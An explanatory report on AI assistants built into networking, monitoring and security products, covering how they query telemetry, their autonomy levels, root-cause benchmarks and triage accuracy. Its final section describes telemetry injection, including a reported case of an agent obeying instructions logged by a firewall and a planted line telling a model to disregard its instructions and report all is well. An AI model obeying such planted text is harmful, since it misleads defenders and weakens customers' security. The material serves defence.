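# AI assistants built into enterprise networking and security products: safety and reliability problems for customers

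## What these assistants are and how they work

Organisations run and defend their computer networks with software that collects data from thousands of devices and displays it for staff to act on. In the last few years, the companies that sell this software have built conversational assistants into it. Here, an assistant is a language model inside a networking, monitoring or security product. Staff ask it questions in ordinary language, and it may call the product's own functions to look something up or change something. The vendor sells the product, the model provider supplies the language model, and the customer is the organisation that uses the product. The vendor and model provider can be the same company.

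Network management products control the switches, wireless access points, firewalls and long-distance links that connect an organisation's offices. Engineers use them to see which devices are down, change a setting on forty switches at once, or find out why a laptop cannot connect to the Wi-Fi. Monitoring products measure whether applications and connections work and how fast they are. Engineers use them for root-cause analysis, which means tracing a fault from its symptoms to its cause. Security operations products are for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. These products are usually built around a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects security logs and raises alerts from them. The team spends much of its day on triage, deciding which alerts are real and urgent and which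 it can close.

All of these products depend on telemetry, the records that systems keep about themselves. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, list the main types as metrics (measurements such as processor load or network delay), logs (records of events, including errors and user activity) and traces (the path that one request takes through a distributed system). Products also generate alerts when they flag something in the data as abnormal. Logs are harder to handle because they are partly prose. A log message mixes fixed wording with parts that vary, and on an office network the varying parts include user names, device names and web addresses typed by people, often from outside the organisation.

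Attempts to automate this work are older than language models. Zhang and colleagues trace the name AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) to the research firm Gartner in 2016. They report that engineers had to prepare data for the earlier tools by hand, that each model did only one task, and that its accuracy fell when the underlying software changed. Tools for automatic repair mostly just sorted incidents or recommended a fix. A language model can process logs, support tickets and manuals without most of that preparation, and it can also write commands.

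### The main assistants on sale

Cisco sells network equipment and ThousandEyes, a product that monitors the paths traffic takes across the internet. Cisco Meraki's *AI Assistant for Networking* lists requests that the assistant in its cloud dashboard can handle. Most are lookups, such as which switches rebooted today. Others are changes, such as adding a firewall rule that blocks all outbound traffic to an address. The assistant became generally available in most regions in October 2025, according to Cisco Meraki's *AI Assistant for Networking Product Updates*, and a slower mode for long investigations entered public beta in June 2026. Cisco also offers AI Canvas, a shared workspace where several software components called agents, each specialized in one product, work on the same investigation. Both the Meraki assistant and AI Canvas can start workflows, set sequences of steps that may alter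 the network, but only after the user approves.

HPE, which bought Juniper Networks in 2025, uses the name Marvis for both a conversational assistant and a set of network repairs. According to Juniper Networks' *Marvis AI Assistant Overview*, the assistant analyses telemetry, logs and configuration, retrieves product manuals and returns troubleshooting steps. Juniper Networks' *Self-Driving Marvis Actions* divides the repairs into driver-assist actions, which a person carries out on Marvis's recommendation, and self-driving actions, which run without a user. Self-driving actions can reset a stuck switch port, shut a port down, upgrade firmware or add a missing VLAN (a virtual subdivision of a network). Specific faults trigger these actions, and Juniper does not say that a language model chooses them, so they may well be conventional automation under the same brand.

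Customers have reason to check the Marvis defaults themselves. Juniper Networks states that permission for self-driving actions is off by default, but it also lists two kinds of port reset as on by default and one radio-channel function that cannot be turned off.

Microsoft's Security Copilot works across the company's security, identity and device-management products. Microsoft describes six of its agents in a text from their public preview. Three triage alerts about phishing emails reported by users, data leaving the organisation and risky behaviour by insiders, and may resolve those alerts based on their own analysis. Another assembles a group of patches for known vulnerabilities but does not apply them. The other two draft a change to access policy and send a weekly briefing on threats. Microsoft has since added many more. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) counted 37 existing agents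 and announced more than 40 new ones, built by itself and its partners, as it brought Security Copilot into the Microsoft 365 E5 subscription. Customers on that plan can therefore acquire an assistant without having looked for one.

Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Google, Splunk, Datadog and Grafana sell similar assistants. The following comparison of Cisco's, HPE's and Microsoft's assistants is based on the vendors' documentation.

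| Assistant | Reads | Proposes | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Meraki AI Assistant (network management) | Device, client and event data | Next steps, configuration workflows | Workflows, after the user approves |
| Cisco AI Canvas (network management, monitoring, security) | Data from several products at once | Investigation plans, next steps, new workflows | Workflows, after the user selects Run |
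| Juniper Networks Marvis, conversational (network management) | Telemetry, logs, configuration, manuals | Troubleshooting steps | None described |
| Juniper Networks Marvis, self-driving actions (network management) | Faults on ports, access points and outside links | A fix for a person to start, where the customer withholds permission | Port resets and shutdowns, VLAN changes, upgrades, with no user involved |
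| Microsoft Security Copilot triage agents (security operations) | Reported phishing, data-loss and insider-risk alerts | A classification of the alert | May resolve the alert with no user involved |
| Microsoft Vulnerability Remediation agent (security operations) | Published vulnerabilities that affect the customer | A group of patches | Nothing; staff apply the patches |

Vendors are moving towards the right-hand column. Microsoft (2026) presented agents that "execute security workflows" at that year's RSA security conference, and HPE (2026) called itself the first and only provider of fully autonomous networking of this type. Both companies cite customer results. HPE's best figure is a fall of about 75% in service-desk tickets at the UK Ministry of Justice, but the ministry's director of technology says only that HPE's approach "contributed to" the fall, which happened during a four-year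 overhaul of the ministry's systems. Microsoft reports that one hospital network saves more than 200 analyst hours a month on phishing alerts. Neither figure measures how often the products make mistakes, and a triage agent can save analysts time even if it wrongly closes alerts.

### One question, from keyboard to network

A network engineer at a company with thirty offices might ask the assistant, "Why is the Leeds office slow?" People will ask questions like this during an outage, but Cisco advises against them. It gives "Why is the network slow?" as an example of what not to write, and recommends naming the fault, the place and the period.

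An assistant's access scope is the data and functions it can reach and the identity under which it reaches them. AI Canvas follows the permissions of the account that signed in, and an investigation across several products needs access to each of them. Some assistants do not use the access scope of the person asking. Microsoft explains that an administrator sets the identity of each Security Copilot agent, either as a managed identity (an account for software) or as a captured user. Such an agent could have wider access than the analyst who reads its output (see *What the assistant can reach and how data can leak*).

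Next the software must work out what "Leeds" refers to. AI Canvas matches names in a question against the customer's inventory of devices. Cisco lists inventories of sites and clients as unsupported. If several devices have Leeds in their names, the engineer gets a list to choose from. If none does, perhaps because the company doesn't name devices by location, the query runs without a matched device.

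The assistant then calls functions that fetch telemetry, such as failed Wi-Fi connections, load on the access points, packet loss on the internet provider's circuit, and recent configuration changes. The Meraki assistant returns only the top 10 records of a large result unless the user asks for more, and Cisco Meraki warns that it may apply different time ranges and filters from the dashboard's. An engineer can therefore see one figure for an office in the assistant and another in the dashboard, each correct for its own period. If a fault appears only in the eleventh record, or began an hour before the chosen time range, the model may never receive the relevant data. Such gaps are one source of the mistakes that researchers have measured with no attacker present (see *Wrong answers when nobody is attacking*).

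The model takes in text and puts out text, and has no direct connection to the devices in Leeds. The surrounding software assembles the input from the vendor's standing instructions, a list of functions the model may call, the earlier conversation, the engineer's question and the telemetry gathered so far. Cisco's assistants can also include uploaded files and the customer's runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems. If the vendor buys its model from another company, this input, including the Leeds device names, may also go to that company's servers.

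The model receives everything in that input as one sequence, with little to distinguish a line from a log from a line written by the vendor. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no account with the customer, only a way to get text into something the assistant will later read. When the hidden instruction, or a planted false explanation, arrives through logs or other telemetry, the attack is telemetry injection (see *Attackers who reach the assistant through logs and alerts*). Vendors filter inputs and outputs. Virtualization Review's *Microsoft Security Copilot Agents* (2025) describes a prompt passing through the relevant product plugins before and after the model, with checks for a malicious prompt from the user and an unsuitable answer. A check on what the engineer typed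 will not alone catch an instruction that came in with the logs.

From here the work goes in rounds. The model puts out a structured request, something like "packet loss, Leeds circuit, last 24 hours". Ordinary software runs the query and adds the result to the text, and the model produces either another request or an answer. The record of these rounds is the evidence trace: what the assistant queried, what came back and what it did, in order. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write it as

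$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n))$$

where $\tau_i$ is one function call with its arguments and $y_i$ is the output of that call. With the trace in hand, a reviewer can compare an answer with its grounds. If the assistant blames congestion on the Leeds circuit and no call in $E$ ever read the traffic on that circuit, the diagnosis is a guess, however well it reads. Cisco's Reasoning mode displays a plan for the engineer to approve before the investigation starts, and a list of completed steps afterwards. Customers cannot assume that every product keeps as much (see *Recording what the assistant does and noticing when it changes or fails*).

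The answer appears on screen as a short explanation with suggested next steps. Reasoning mode adds the supporting evidence and lists any missing data or access restrictions that limited the investigation. Marvis cites Juniper's documentation, which helps users confirm what an error code means but not whether a particular switch has that error. Cisco Meraki recommends that users validate the assistant's suggestions and actions, "especially for critical configurations or troubleshooting". The final check is therefore left to an engineer who asked the assistant because they were short of time (see *Whether human review catches the errors*).

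Sometimes the assistant recommends a workflow that would change the network, for example by rebooting the access points in Leeds. In AI Canvas, selecting the workflow opens a form with some values already filled in from the conversation. The engineer corrects any wrong values, moves to a review screen and selects Run. Cisco cautions users to confirm that the target cannot include unintended devices, networks or users. A wrong value from the conversation will be used unless somebody notices it (see *When the assistant changes a live network or security control*). The Meraki dashboard has a similar step, to which Cisco added fuller details in September 2026. The dashboard also limits each organisation to ten assistant-generated workflows per day.

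### Read, propose, execute

How much a wrong answer costs depends on what the assistant may do with it. Bilal and colleagues divide the tools available at a given level of authority $k$ into three sets:

$$T_k = T_k^{\text{read}} \cup T_k^{\text{propose}} \cup T_k^{\text{execute}}$$

Read tools retrieve evidence. Propose tools produce reports, hypotheses, plans or drafts of a configuration change. Execute tools apply a change to a running system. The survey uses this division to define four levels of assistant. The lowest, a copilot, searches, summarises and suggests queries. The next, an analyst, runs diagnostic queries, weighs several possible causes and hands over to a person when doubt remains. The third, a planner-executor, drafts changes and may apply some of them through a short list of approved functions. The highest, a closed-loop system, continuously monitors, makes repairs and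 checks them, within a narrow range of permitted actions.

Each rung of the ladder carries obligations, which the survey writes as a contract, $C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)$. The contract specifies the tools ($T_k$), the evidence the assistant must collect before it concludes or acts ($R_k$), and the gates ($G_k$), which are checks outside the model that an action must pass before it takes effect. $U_k$ covers rollout, reversal and audit, including staged rollout, which applies a change to a few systems first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. $B_k$ sets budgets for cost, delay, uncertainty and risk. Bilal and colleagues argue that verification and reversal are required once $T_k^{\text{execute}}$ contains any tools.

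The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Suppose the Leeds office is slow because of packet loss on the internet provider's circuit, but the assistant blames the switch port that connects the office to it. If the assistant can only read data, the engineer spends twenty minutes checking a healthy port. If it can propose changes, it presents the same mistake as a finished change with reasons attached, and the engineer has to find the flaw in something that looks complete. If it can execute changes, it resets the port and the office loses its connection, possibly including the one the engineer would have used to log in and fix the problem. If it applies the fix to every office with the same symptom, thirty offices lose their connections. The number of systems or users that one wrong action affects is called its blast radius.

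Bilal and colleagues say this link between authority and severity rests on qualitative reasoning and that they have not measured it. Among 185 sources, they found 13 operational systems built on language models and tested on real or realistic work: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, and none had been tested through the whole sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and reversal. The search ran to 28 August 2026, almost four months after HPE declared its network fully autonomous. HPE's product may do what the company claims, since the researchers acknowledge that some deployed systems are described only in company documents or not at all. But a customer who buys a product at the highest level of autonomy is doing so before published evidence supports it.

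The self-driving Marvis actions keep to a narrow range. Juniper Networks limits port resets to three attempts, after which the fault goes to a person, and upgrades only one access point at a site in any 24 hours. Triage agents are harder to classify. Closing an alert changes no cabling or settings, but it is an executed action with consequences, because people stop investigating. Microsoft maintains that none of its six agents takes an action that staff cannot undo, and gives the status of an alert as its example. Staff can reopen a genuine alert that an agent closed, but they cannot undo the hours an intruder gained in the meantime.

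### What sets this apart from an office assistant

An assistant that summarises email and drafts documents can also invent facts or follow hidden instructions, but in network and security work, hostile text is a routine part of the input. Every failed login leaves a user name in a log, and an attacker may have typed it. A phishing triage agent works entirely on messages that may have been written to deceive the reader. Bilal and colleagues grade operational material by how far an assistant may rely on it. They treat signed configuration baselines as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and log strings that users can influence as untrusted. Under their rule, untrusted material may suggest a hypothesis but must never lead to a change without an independent check. Telemetry is hard to grade as a whole because a single log line can contain both a reliable timestamp and a field that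 an unknown person filled in.

The data is also more dangerous to leak than most office files, because it describes the customer's defences. Cisco suggests the prompt "Which security advisories are affecting my devices?", and a good answer lists equipment with known vulnerabilities. Another suggested prompt is for finding out who is connected to the VPN, the encrypted link for remote staff, and the answer would identify people whose credentials give access to it. Administrators need this information, but an intruder who had taken over one employee's account could also use it to choose their next target.

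Some assistants can change the customer's network. Cisco's sample workflows include quarantining a device and disabling a guest wireless network, and Marvis can shut a port. Stored feedback can also weaken protection, less visibly. Security Copilot agents store feedback from authorised staff and apply it to later runs. In Microsoft's example, an analyst notes that mail from a certain training supplier is not phishing unless the link leads to malware. Administrators can decide who may give such feedback, and can view, edit and delete what the agent has stored. Without those limits, a single note from the wrong person could create a lasting exemption in the customer's email defences.

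## Wrong answers when nobody is attacking

Assistants also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with their data. These mistakes can occur at any stage between the engineer's question and the finished configuration, and most produce an answer that reads just like a correct one.

### Ordinary errors

Some errors begin with a query that runs but requests the wrong data. Suppose the Leeds office lost a fifth of its packets for twenty minutes this morning. If the assistant requests average packet loss over 24 hours, it gets about 0.3% and reports a healthy circuit. If it requests 9 to 10 a.m. from logs that use Universal Time, it gets the wrong hour during British Summer Time. Both queries return a believable number and no error message. Cruder mistakes tend to be corrected because they do trigger an error. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that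 wrote a faulty database query, hit an error and fixed the query on its own.

A false root cause is harder to spot, because the blamed component often really is misbehaving. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new release of a payment service that stores objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills up and the service stalls. The checkout service retries its slow calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further. The paper defines the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. An assistant that blames the checkout service has mistaken a symptom for the cause. If it recommends restarting the payment service, the restart may help for a while and make the wrong diagnosis seem correct.

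Missing telemetry can make a failed service look healthy. Bi and colleagues studied a case in which a fault cut off an online shop's inventory service. Requests to it fell from about 1,450 a minute to none, and a service that receives no requests records no failed ones. The errors appeared in the cart service, which depended on it. Two statistical methods that look for rising measurements ranked the inventory request count second to last among 373. A language-model agent that followed the failing calls stopped at the cart service. The same model found the inventory fault when it had the cart's logs, where "connection refused" lines rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. In Leeds, a dead access point would report no failed Wi-Fi connections, so an assistant that counts failures could rank its floor as the best in the building.

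An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat missing data as a sign of a fault. Measurements often go missing in transmission or storage, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. The assistant has to check whether a device is healthy, silent or no longer sending data, which usually takes a separate query.

An assistant can give wrong answers when it treats old documents as current. For example, a runbook may describe a wireless controller that the company replaced last year. Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure these assistants introduce, and Zhao and colleagues note that the links between services, machines and owners change with every deployment. Even an up-to-date procedure can be wrong for the case at hand. In the inventory case, one published agent matched the incident to a generic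 procedure with no step for reading logs and settled on the cart after a single round.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) tested one such rule by removing it. The rule told the agent to prefer whichever component showed an anomaly first, which sounds sensible because causes come before effects. Without it, the agent solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first minutes of each recording often contained lingering effects of the previous fault. This was a single run without a significance test, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the example shows how a reasonable runbook instruction can mislead an assistant.

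A model may also invent a command or a setting, for instance by mixing the syntax of two vendors or two firmware versions. This is often the least harmful kind of wrong answer, because a device rejects a command it does not recognise. An invented dashboard menu is worse, because an engineer may spend part of an outage looking for it. The worst case is a command that exists but does something else on that firmware.

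The last type of error passes every syntax check. Suppose staff in Leeds cannot print from the guest Wi-Fi, and the assistant drafts a firewall rule that lets guests reach the printer's subnet. The rule is valid and printing works, but company policy bars guests from the internal network, and the subnet also holds the door-access system. A valid rule can also fail to block traffic it was meant to block, because it sits below a broader rule that allows everything. Bilal and colleagues point out that network engineering already has mature tools for checking whether a change breaks a policy or cuts off a destination. But those tools can only check policies written in a form that software can test, and "guests must never reach the door system" may exist only in an engineer's memory.

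### How often models find the cause

Researchers usually measure diagnosis by breaking a test system on purpose, recording its telemetry and asking a model to find the fault. Most of the test systems are microservice applications, made up of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. They often run under Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and moves those programs across machines. None of the systems below is an office network of switches and access points, so the scores are only a rough guide to how an assistant would handle the question about Leeds.

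Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab deploys a live application, injects a fault and covers detection, localisation, diagnosis and repair (*RIVA*, 2026). In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran its 86 tasks and reported separate results on 63 that they had kept out of training.

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) benchmark contains 335 failures from three company systems. In January 2025, the best entry on its leaderboard, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of them. Gopal and Krishnan reran the benchmark's agent on a later model, GPT-5.2. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, but its *OpenRCA* page includes no other model. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 failures and also records how each fault spread from its cause to the visible symptom.

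ITBench is a benchmark from IBM. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) introduced a version with 59 Kubernetes incidents, including 19 new ones that were kept private. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. RCAtlas is the newest of the diagnosis sets, with 90 cases that Bi and colleagues drew from eight public datasets.

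| Benchmark | What earns credit | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Completing the task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 41.3% of 63 tasks | March 2026 |
| OpenRCA | Every requested item correct (component, reason, start time) | GPT-5.2: 11% to 29%, depending on the system | July 2026 |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | The exact set of causes | Average of 11 models: 20.7% | June 2026 |
| ITBench-AA | Finding every cause, with deductions for false ones | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56.2% | November 2026 |
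| RCAtlas | A correct cause as the first answer | GPT-6.1 Sol: 87.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 86.7% | October 2026 |

Part of the spread in scores comes from newer models, but the scoring rules also differ a great deal. When an incident has two real causes, ITBench-AA gives a model two thirds for naming both plus one component that wasn't at fault, and zero for naming only one cause. RCAtlas gives full marks for naming only one, provided that the model lists it first. OpenRCA also requires the start time to within a minute when the question asks for it. A customer who hears that a model "finds the root cause 87% of the time" should therefore ask what the model had to name to be counted as correct.

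The RCAtlas cases are also easier to diagnose than real incidents. Each method receives the period of the fault, a list of candidate components and a quiet period for comparison. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and found 348 eligible. They rejected 56 because neither a judge model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault in the telemetry, but operations staff can't reject such incidents.

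The software around the model matters as much as the model. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier model, inside several published diagnosis agents and inside Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. It found the cause in 24% of cases in one published agent, 54% in two others and 69% in Codex, where the model chose what to look at. The researchers had to rebuild some of the published agents from their papers, so the exact gaps may be off. Still, customers can tell little about how well a product diagnoses faults from the name of its model.

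Results also vary from run to run. Luna in Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same 90 cases, while the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%. Results vary between customers too. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, tested choosing a diagnosis method for a new system by its scores on other systems. This picked the worse method on up to 5 of 11 subsystems, and in the worst case the chosen method scored 24.8 percentage points lower than the better one. A trial on the customer's own past incidents is therefore a better guide than a leaderboard ranking.

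ExCyTIn-Bench, a 2025 security investigation benchmark from Microsoft researchers, tests how well a model answers questions about simulated attacks by querying security logs. CyberSOCEval, released the same year by Meta and CrowdStrike, consists of multiple-choice questions about malware and threat reports. Because both start from a known attack or known malware, a high score on either would not show that a model can correctly dismiss harmless alerts, which is most of the work in triage.

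NetConfEval, a 2024 benchmark for network configuration, tests how well models turn written requirements into formal specifications and device settings. Its original scores are for an earlier generation of models. Bilal and colleagues found the evidence on configuration more limited than the evidence on lookups and diagnosis, so customers have the least information about the task where a mistake can do the most damage.

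### Right component, wrong reason

A model can also name the right component without working out what happened. In Fang and colleagues' tests, models named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but could connect it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) found the same problem using 754 faults on two test applications. GPT-5 identified the correct cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other.

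Cheaper models can do much worse. In *OpsLLM*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-flash, Qwen-plus and Kimi-K2 on 150 injected faults. All three scored below 42%, and the rate of misaligned reasoning, where a model identified the right component but the wrong fault, ranged from 66% to 100%.

A lucky guess still points the engineer to the right device, which is useful if a person then investigates. It is much less useful when the assistant proposes or executes changes, because the right repair depends on the cause of the fault. An assistant that correctly identifies a switch in Leeds but attributes the fault to its firmware will propose an upgrade, which won't fix the damaged cable.

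### How errors add up over many steps

An investigation is a chain of queries, readings and choices. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^n$. For twenty steps that are each 99% reliable:

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

If an AI assistant's investigation took 20 steps, and each step had an independent 99% chance of being correct, about 18% of investigations would contain an error. At 95% per step, about 64% would.

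Real steps are not independent, which can help or hurt. A model may notice a contradiction and go back, as the one with the faulty query did, or it may pick the wrong device at step three and carry out the remaining seventeen steps correctly on that device. Failures also often occur together. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* analysed 310 ITBench runs by three models and counted 2.6 distinct failure modes per run even for Gemini-3-Flash, which it describes as failing cleanly.

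The evidence is mixed on whether shorter investigations are safer. Bi and colleagues also tried giving Luna a prepared package of evidence in a single call. That method failed all three attempts on 26% of the cases, compared with 14% to 16% for the two methods that let the model keep investigating. But switching the database-querying agent from Luna to Sol, a stronger model, cut its calls per case from about 20 to 9 and raised its accuracy by 14 points. Telling the same model to reason harder added only 2 to 4 points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

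Artificial Analysis and IBM report that models which over-investigate an incident tend to list side effects and other components that were not at fault among the causes. At the launch of ITBench-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. A customer who pays for a slower "deep" mode should therefore test whether it improves the answers or only makes them longer.

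### What an accuracy figure for alerts means

Triage has a problem that diagnosis benchmarks hide, which is that real attacks are rare. Take an invented SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real. Its assistant catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly escalates 2% of the rest. It finds 19 attacks, misses 1 and raises about 200 false alarms. The share of its escalations that are real is

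$$\frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 9{,}980} \approx \frac{19}{219} \approx 9\%$$

Now compare it with an assistant that closes every alert without reading it.

| | Assistant | Closes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| False alarms per day | About 200 | 0 |
| Share of escalations that are real | About 9% | No escalations |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 98.0% | 99.8% |

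The useless assistant has higher accuracy. A product advertised with 99% agreement may be excellent, or it may miss every attack. Customers need to know how many real attacks the assistant closed and how many harmless alerts it escalated. The second number has to be very small. For half the escalations in this SOC to be real, the assistant could escalate only about 0.2% of harmless alerts, a tenth of its present rate.

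The choice of test alerts can greatly change how accurate an assistant appears. Suppose a vendor tests an assistant on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless alerts. It catches 950 attacks and wrongly escalates 20 harmless alerts, so 98% of its escalations are real. At the customer's site, the same assistant has the same error rates, but only 9% of its escalations are real. Both figures are correct. They differ because attacks made up half the test set but are a far smaller share of the customer's daily alerts. A vendor may also have tested only one kind of alert, such as phishing reports, which is little evidence of how the assistant handles a strange login from a service account.

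Vendors can compare the assistant's verdicts with those of human analysts, who have already closed thousands of alerts, but the analysts may be wrong. If they overlooked five of the 20 attacks and the assistant closes the same five, those five count as successes. Experts also disagree with one another. When Gopal and Krishnan had two engineers classify why a diagnosis had failed, with the correct cause in front of them, the two agreed at a kappa of 0.625, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is even weaker if analysts saw the assistant's verdict before giving their own (see *Whether human review catches the errors*).

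Prose answers are often scored by how closely their wording matches a reference answer, which barely measures correctness. When He and colleagues tested this method on 1,500 questions about operations, more than 80% of the answers in the top fifth for similarity had errors of detail. The method can also give correct answers low scores. For example, "restart the service" and "reboot the application" mean the same thing but share few words.

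Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is another generous measure. Yang and colleagues report that their system solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's tasks at least once in five tries, but an engineer handling an outage doesn't know which of five answers is right.

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by its source: an offline benchmark, a replay of past production incidents, a deployment or user study, or a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm. A deployment shows that people use the product, but only the controlled comparison shows that outcomes improved. Of the 22 systems they audited, two had permission to change anything, and neither had evidence from a controlled comparison. The savings that Microsoft and HPE cite would not reach the top grade either.

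### What grounding, stated confidence and refusal improve

The usual remedy for invented answers is grounding, in which software retrieves the customer's telemetry and documents and the model answers from them. Grounding is necessary because a model's training data can't include which switch rebooted this morning, but the model can still answer wrongly when it has the right data. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's test sets, the extracted data contained anomalies for the component at fault in 69 of 70 cases, but GPT-5.2 gave a fully correct answer in only 12.

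Knowing how that particular system tends to fail helped a good deal. Gopal and Krishnan took diagnosed incidents from one deployment of a shopping platform, gave the model the correct answers and had it trace the evidence that led to each. They used these traces to extract rules for telling faults apart, and discarded any rule that did not cite concrete data. On a second deployment, the rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28 out of 78, a gain that held up after statistical correction.

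In a control, the same model wrote rules for the same faults but saw only the names of the faults and the list of available measurements. With those rules it solved 15 cases. The control rules may have read just as well as the grounded ones, but 53 of their 180 citations of a warning sign pointed to a measurement that never showed an anomaly in the data, compared with 1 of 168 for the grounded rules.

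This result has limits. The two deployments shared a design and a list of possible faults, most of the scores come from single runs, and 50 of the 78 cases remained unsolved. A customer also needs a good archive of past incidents with confirmed causes, and many have tickets that were closed after a reboot without one.

Grounding also lets an answer cite its sources. In the inventory case, the single-call method's answer cited the log entry it was based on, so an engineer could have checked the claim in a minute. Citations help only if they support the conclusion and somebody reads them.

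Stated confidence is harder to assess. An assistant's claim to be 90% sure is useful if about nine in ten such answers are right, a property called calibration. Bilal and colleagues want evaluations to measure calibration, but none of the scoring rules in the table of benchmarks gives credit for it, so a confident wrong answer scores the same as a doubtful one. Yang and colleagues included calibration in their system's training reward by penalizing high confidence at the first step, but it made up only 5% of the reward, the smallest of six parts. Until a vendor can show how often its "high confidence" answers are correct, staff should not treat the label as evidence that an answer is right.

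Asking the same question again gives a rough check. In Bi and colleagues' tests, Luna got about a third of the cases right on some passes and wrong on others when it could query the data itself. The share for Sol was 7% to 8%. If the answer changes, the engineer has good reason to investigate by hand, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong, because a model can miss the same case every time.

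Declining to answer should help most when evidence is missing. An assistant that reports "no data from the Leeds circuit since 08:40" avoids treating missing data as a sign that the circuit is healthy. Cisco's Reasoning mode takes a step in this direction by listing missing data. Benchmarks do little to encourage such answers. RCAtlas gives an unanswered case zero, the same as a wrong answer, and ITBench-AA gives zero to any answer that leaves out a cause, so a model built to do well on these tests should always guess. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro finished only 69 to 86 of the 90 RCAtlas cases, depending on the method, and scored zero on the rest. Those were unfinished runs rather than deliberate refusals, but RCAtlas scores both the same way.

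In triage, a refusal means handing the alert to a person, which gives analysts more to read. Suppose the assistant in the invented SOC hands analysts every alert it is unsure about, including the one attack it would have missed and 300 harmless alerts it would have closed. Analysts then read about 520 alerts a day instead of 219, and all 20 attacks reach them. If the assistant is unsure about 300 harmless alerts but not about that attack, analysts do the extra reading and the attack still gets through. A vendor that offers a refusal option should therefore be able to say what share of the attacks the assistant would otherwise miss reach analysts this way, and how many extra alerts a day analysts have to read.

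## Attackers who reach the assistant through logs and alerts

In telemetry injection, an outsider tries to cause a mistake by writing part of the data the assistant reads. The mistakes described so far happen without such tampering.

### How outsiders' text gets into telemetry

When a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the web server records an error. The entry usually includes the requested address and the browser identifier, a short line of text that describes the visitor's software. The visitor supplies both and can put almost any text in them. The same is true of the user name in a failed login and the device name of a phone that joins a guest Wi-Fi network.

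Logging software copies these values unchanged because staff need them. An engineer needs to see the address that failed to repair a broken link, and an analyst needs to see what the attacker typed to recognise an attack on a database. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that triggering errors is a reliable way for attackers to get text into logs, because applications tend to record a failure together with the input that caused it.

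The text of a blocked request can still reach an AI assistant through the logs. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports an attack in which Cloudflare's firewall rejected a malicious request but logged it word for word. An AI agent then read the log entry and followed the instructions in it. Outsiders can also get text into intrusion alerts, error trackers, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts, support tickets and vendor bulletins, according to a security adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026).

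Planted text has no effect until the system records it, the assistant retrieves that record and the model acts on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{recorded}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{recorded}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Many tests give the text directly to the model, so they measure only the last factor. The other two can stop an attack by accident. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a single planted record among 100 logs had no effect because the search step never selected it. An assistant that returns only ten records from a large result may also leave out the planted one. But sending requests takes an attacker almost no effort, so they can easily plant hundreds of records instead of one. The errors these requests cause are also the ones an engineer will ask the assistant to explain.

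### Planted commands and planted explanations

Attackers can plant an order to the model, such as to disregard its instructions and report that all is well, or they can plant a false explanation for a fault. For example, when visitors to the company's website start seeing errors, an attacker could plant a log line that attributes the errors to an outdated component and names an update that fixes them. The line answers the engineer's question without giving the model an order.

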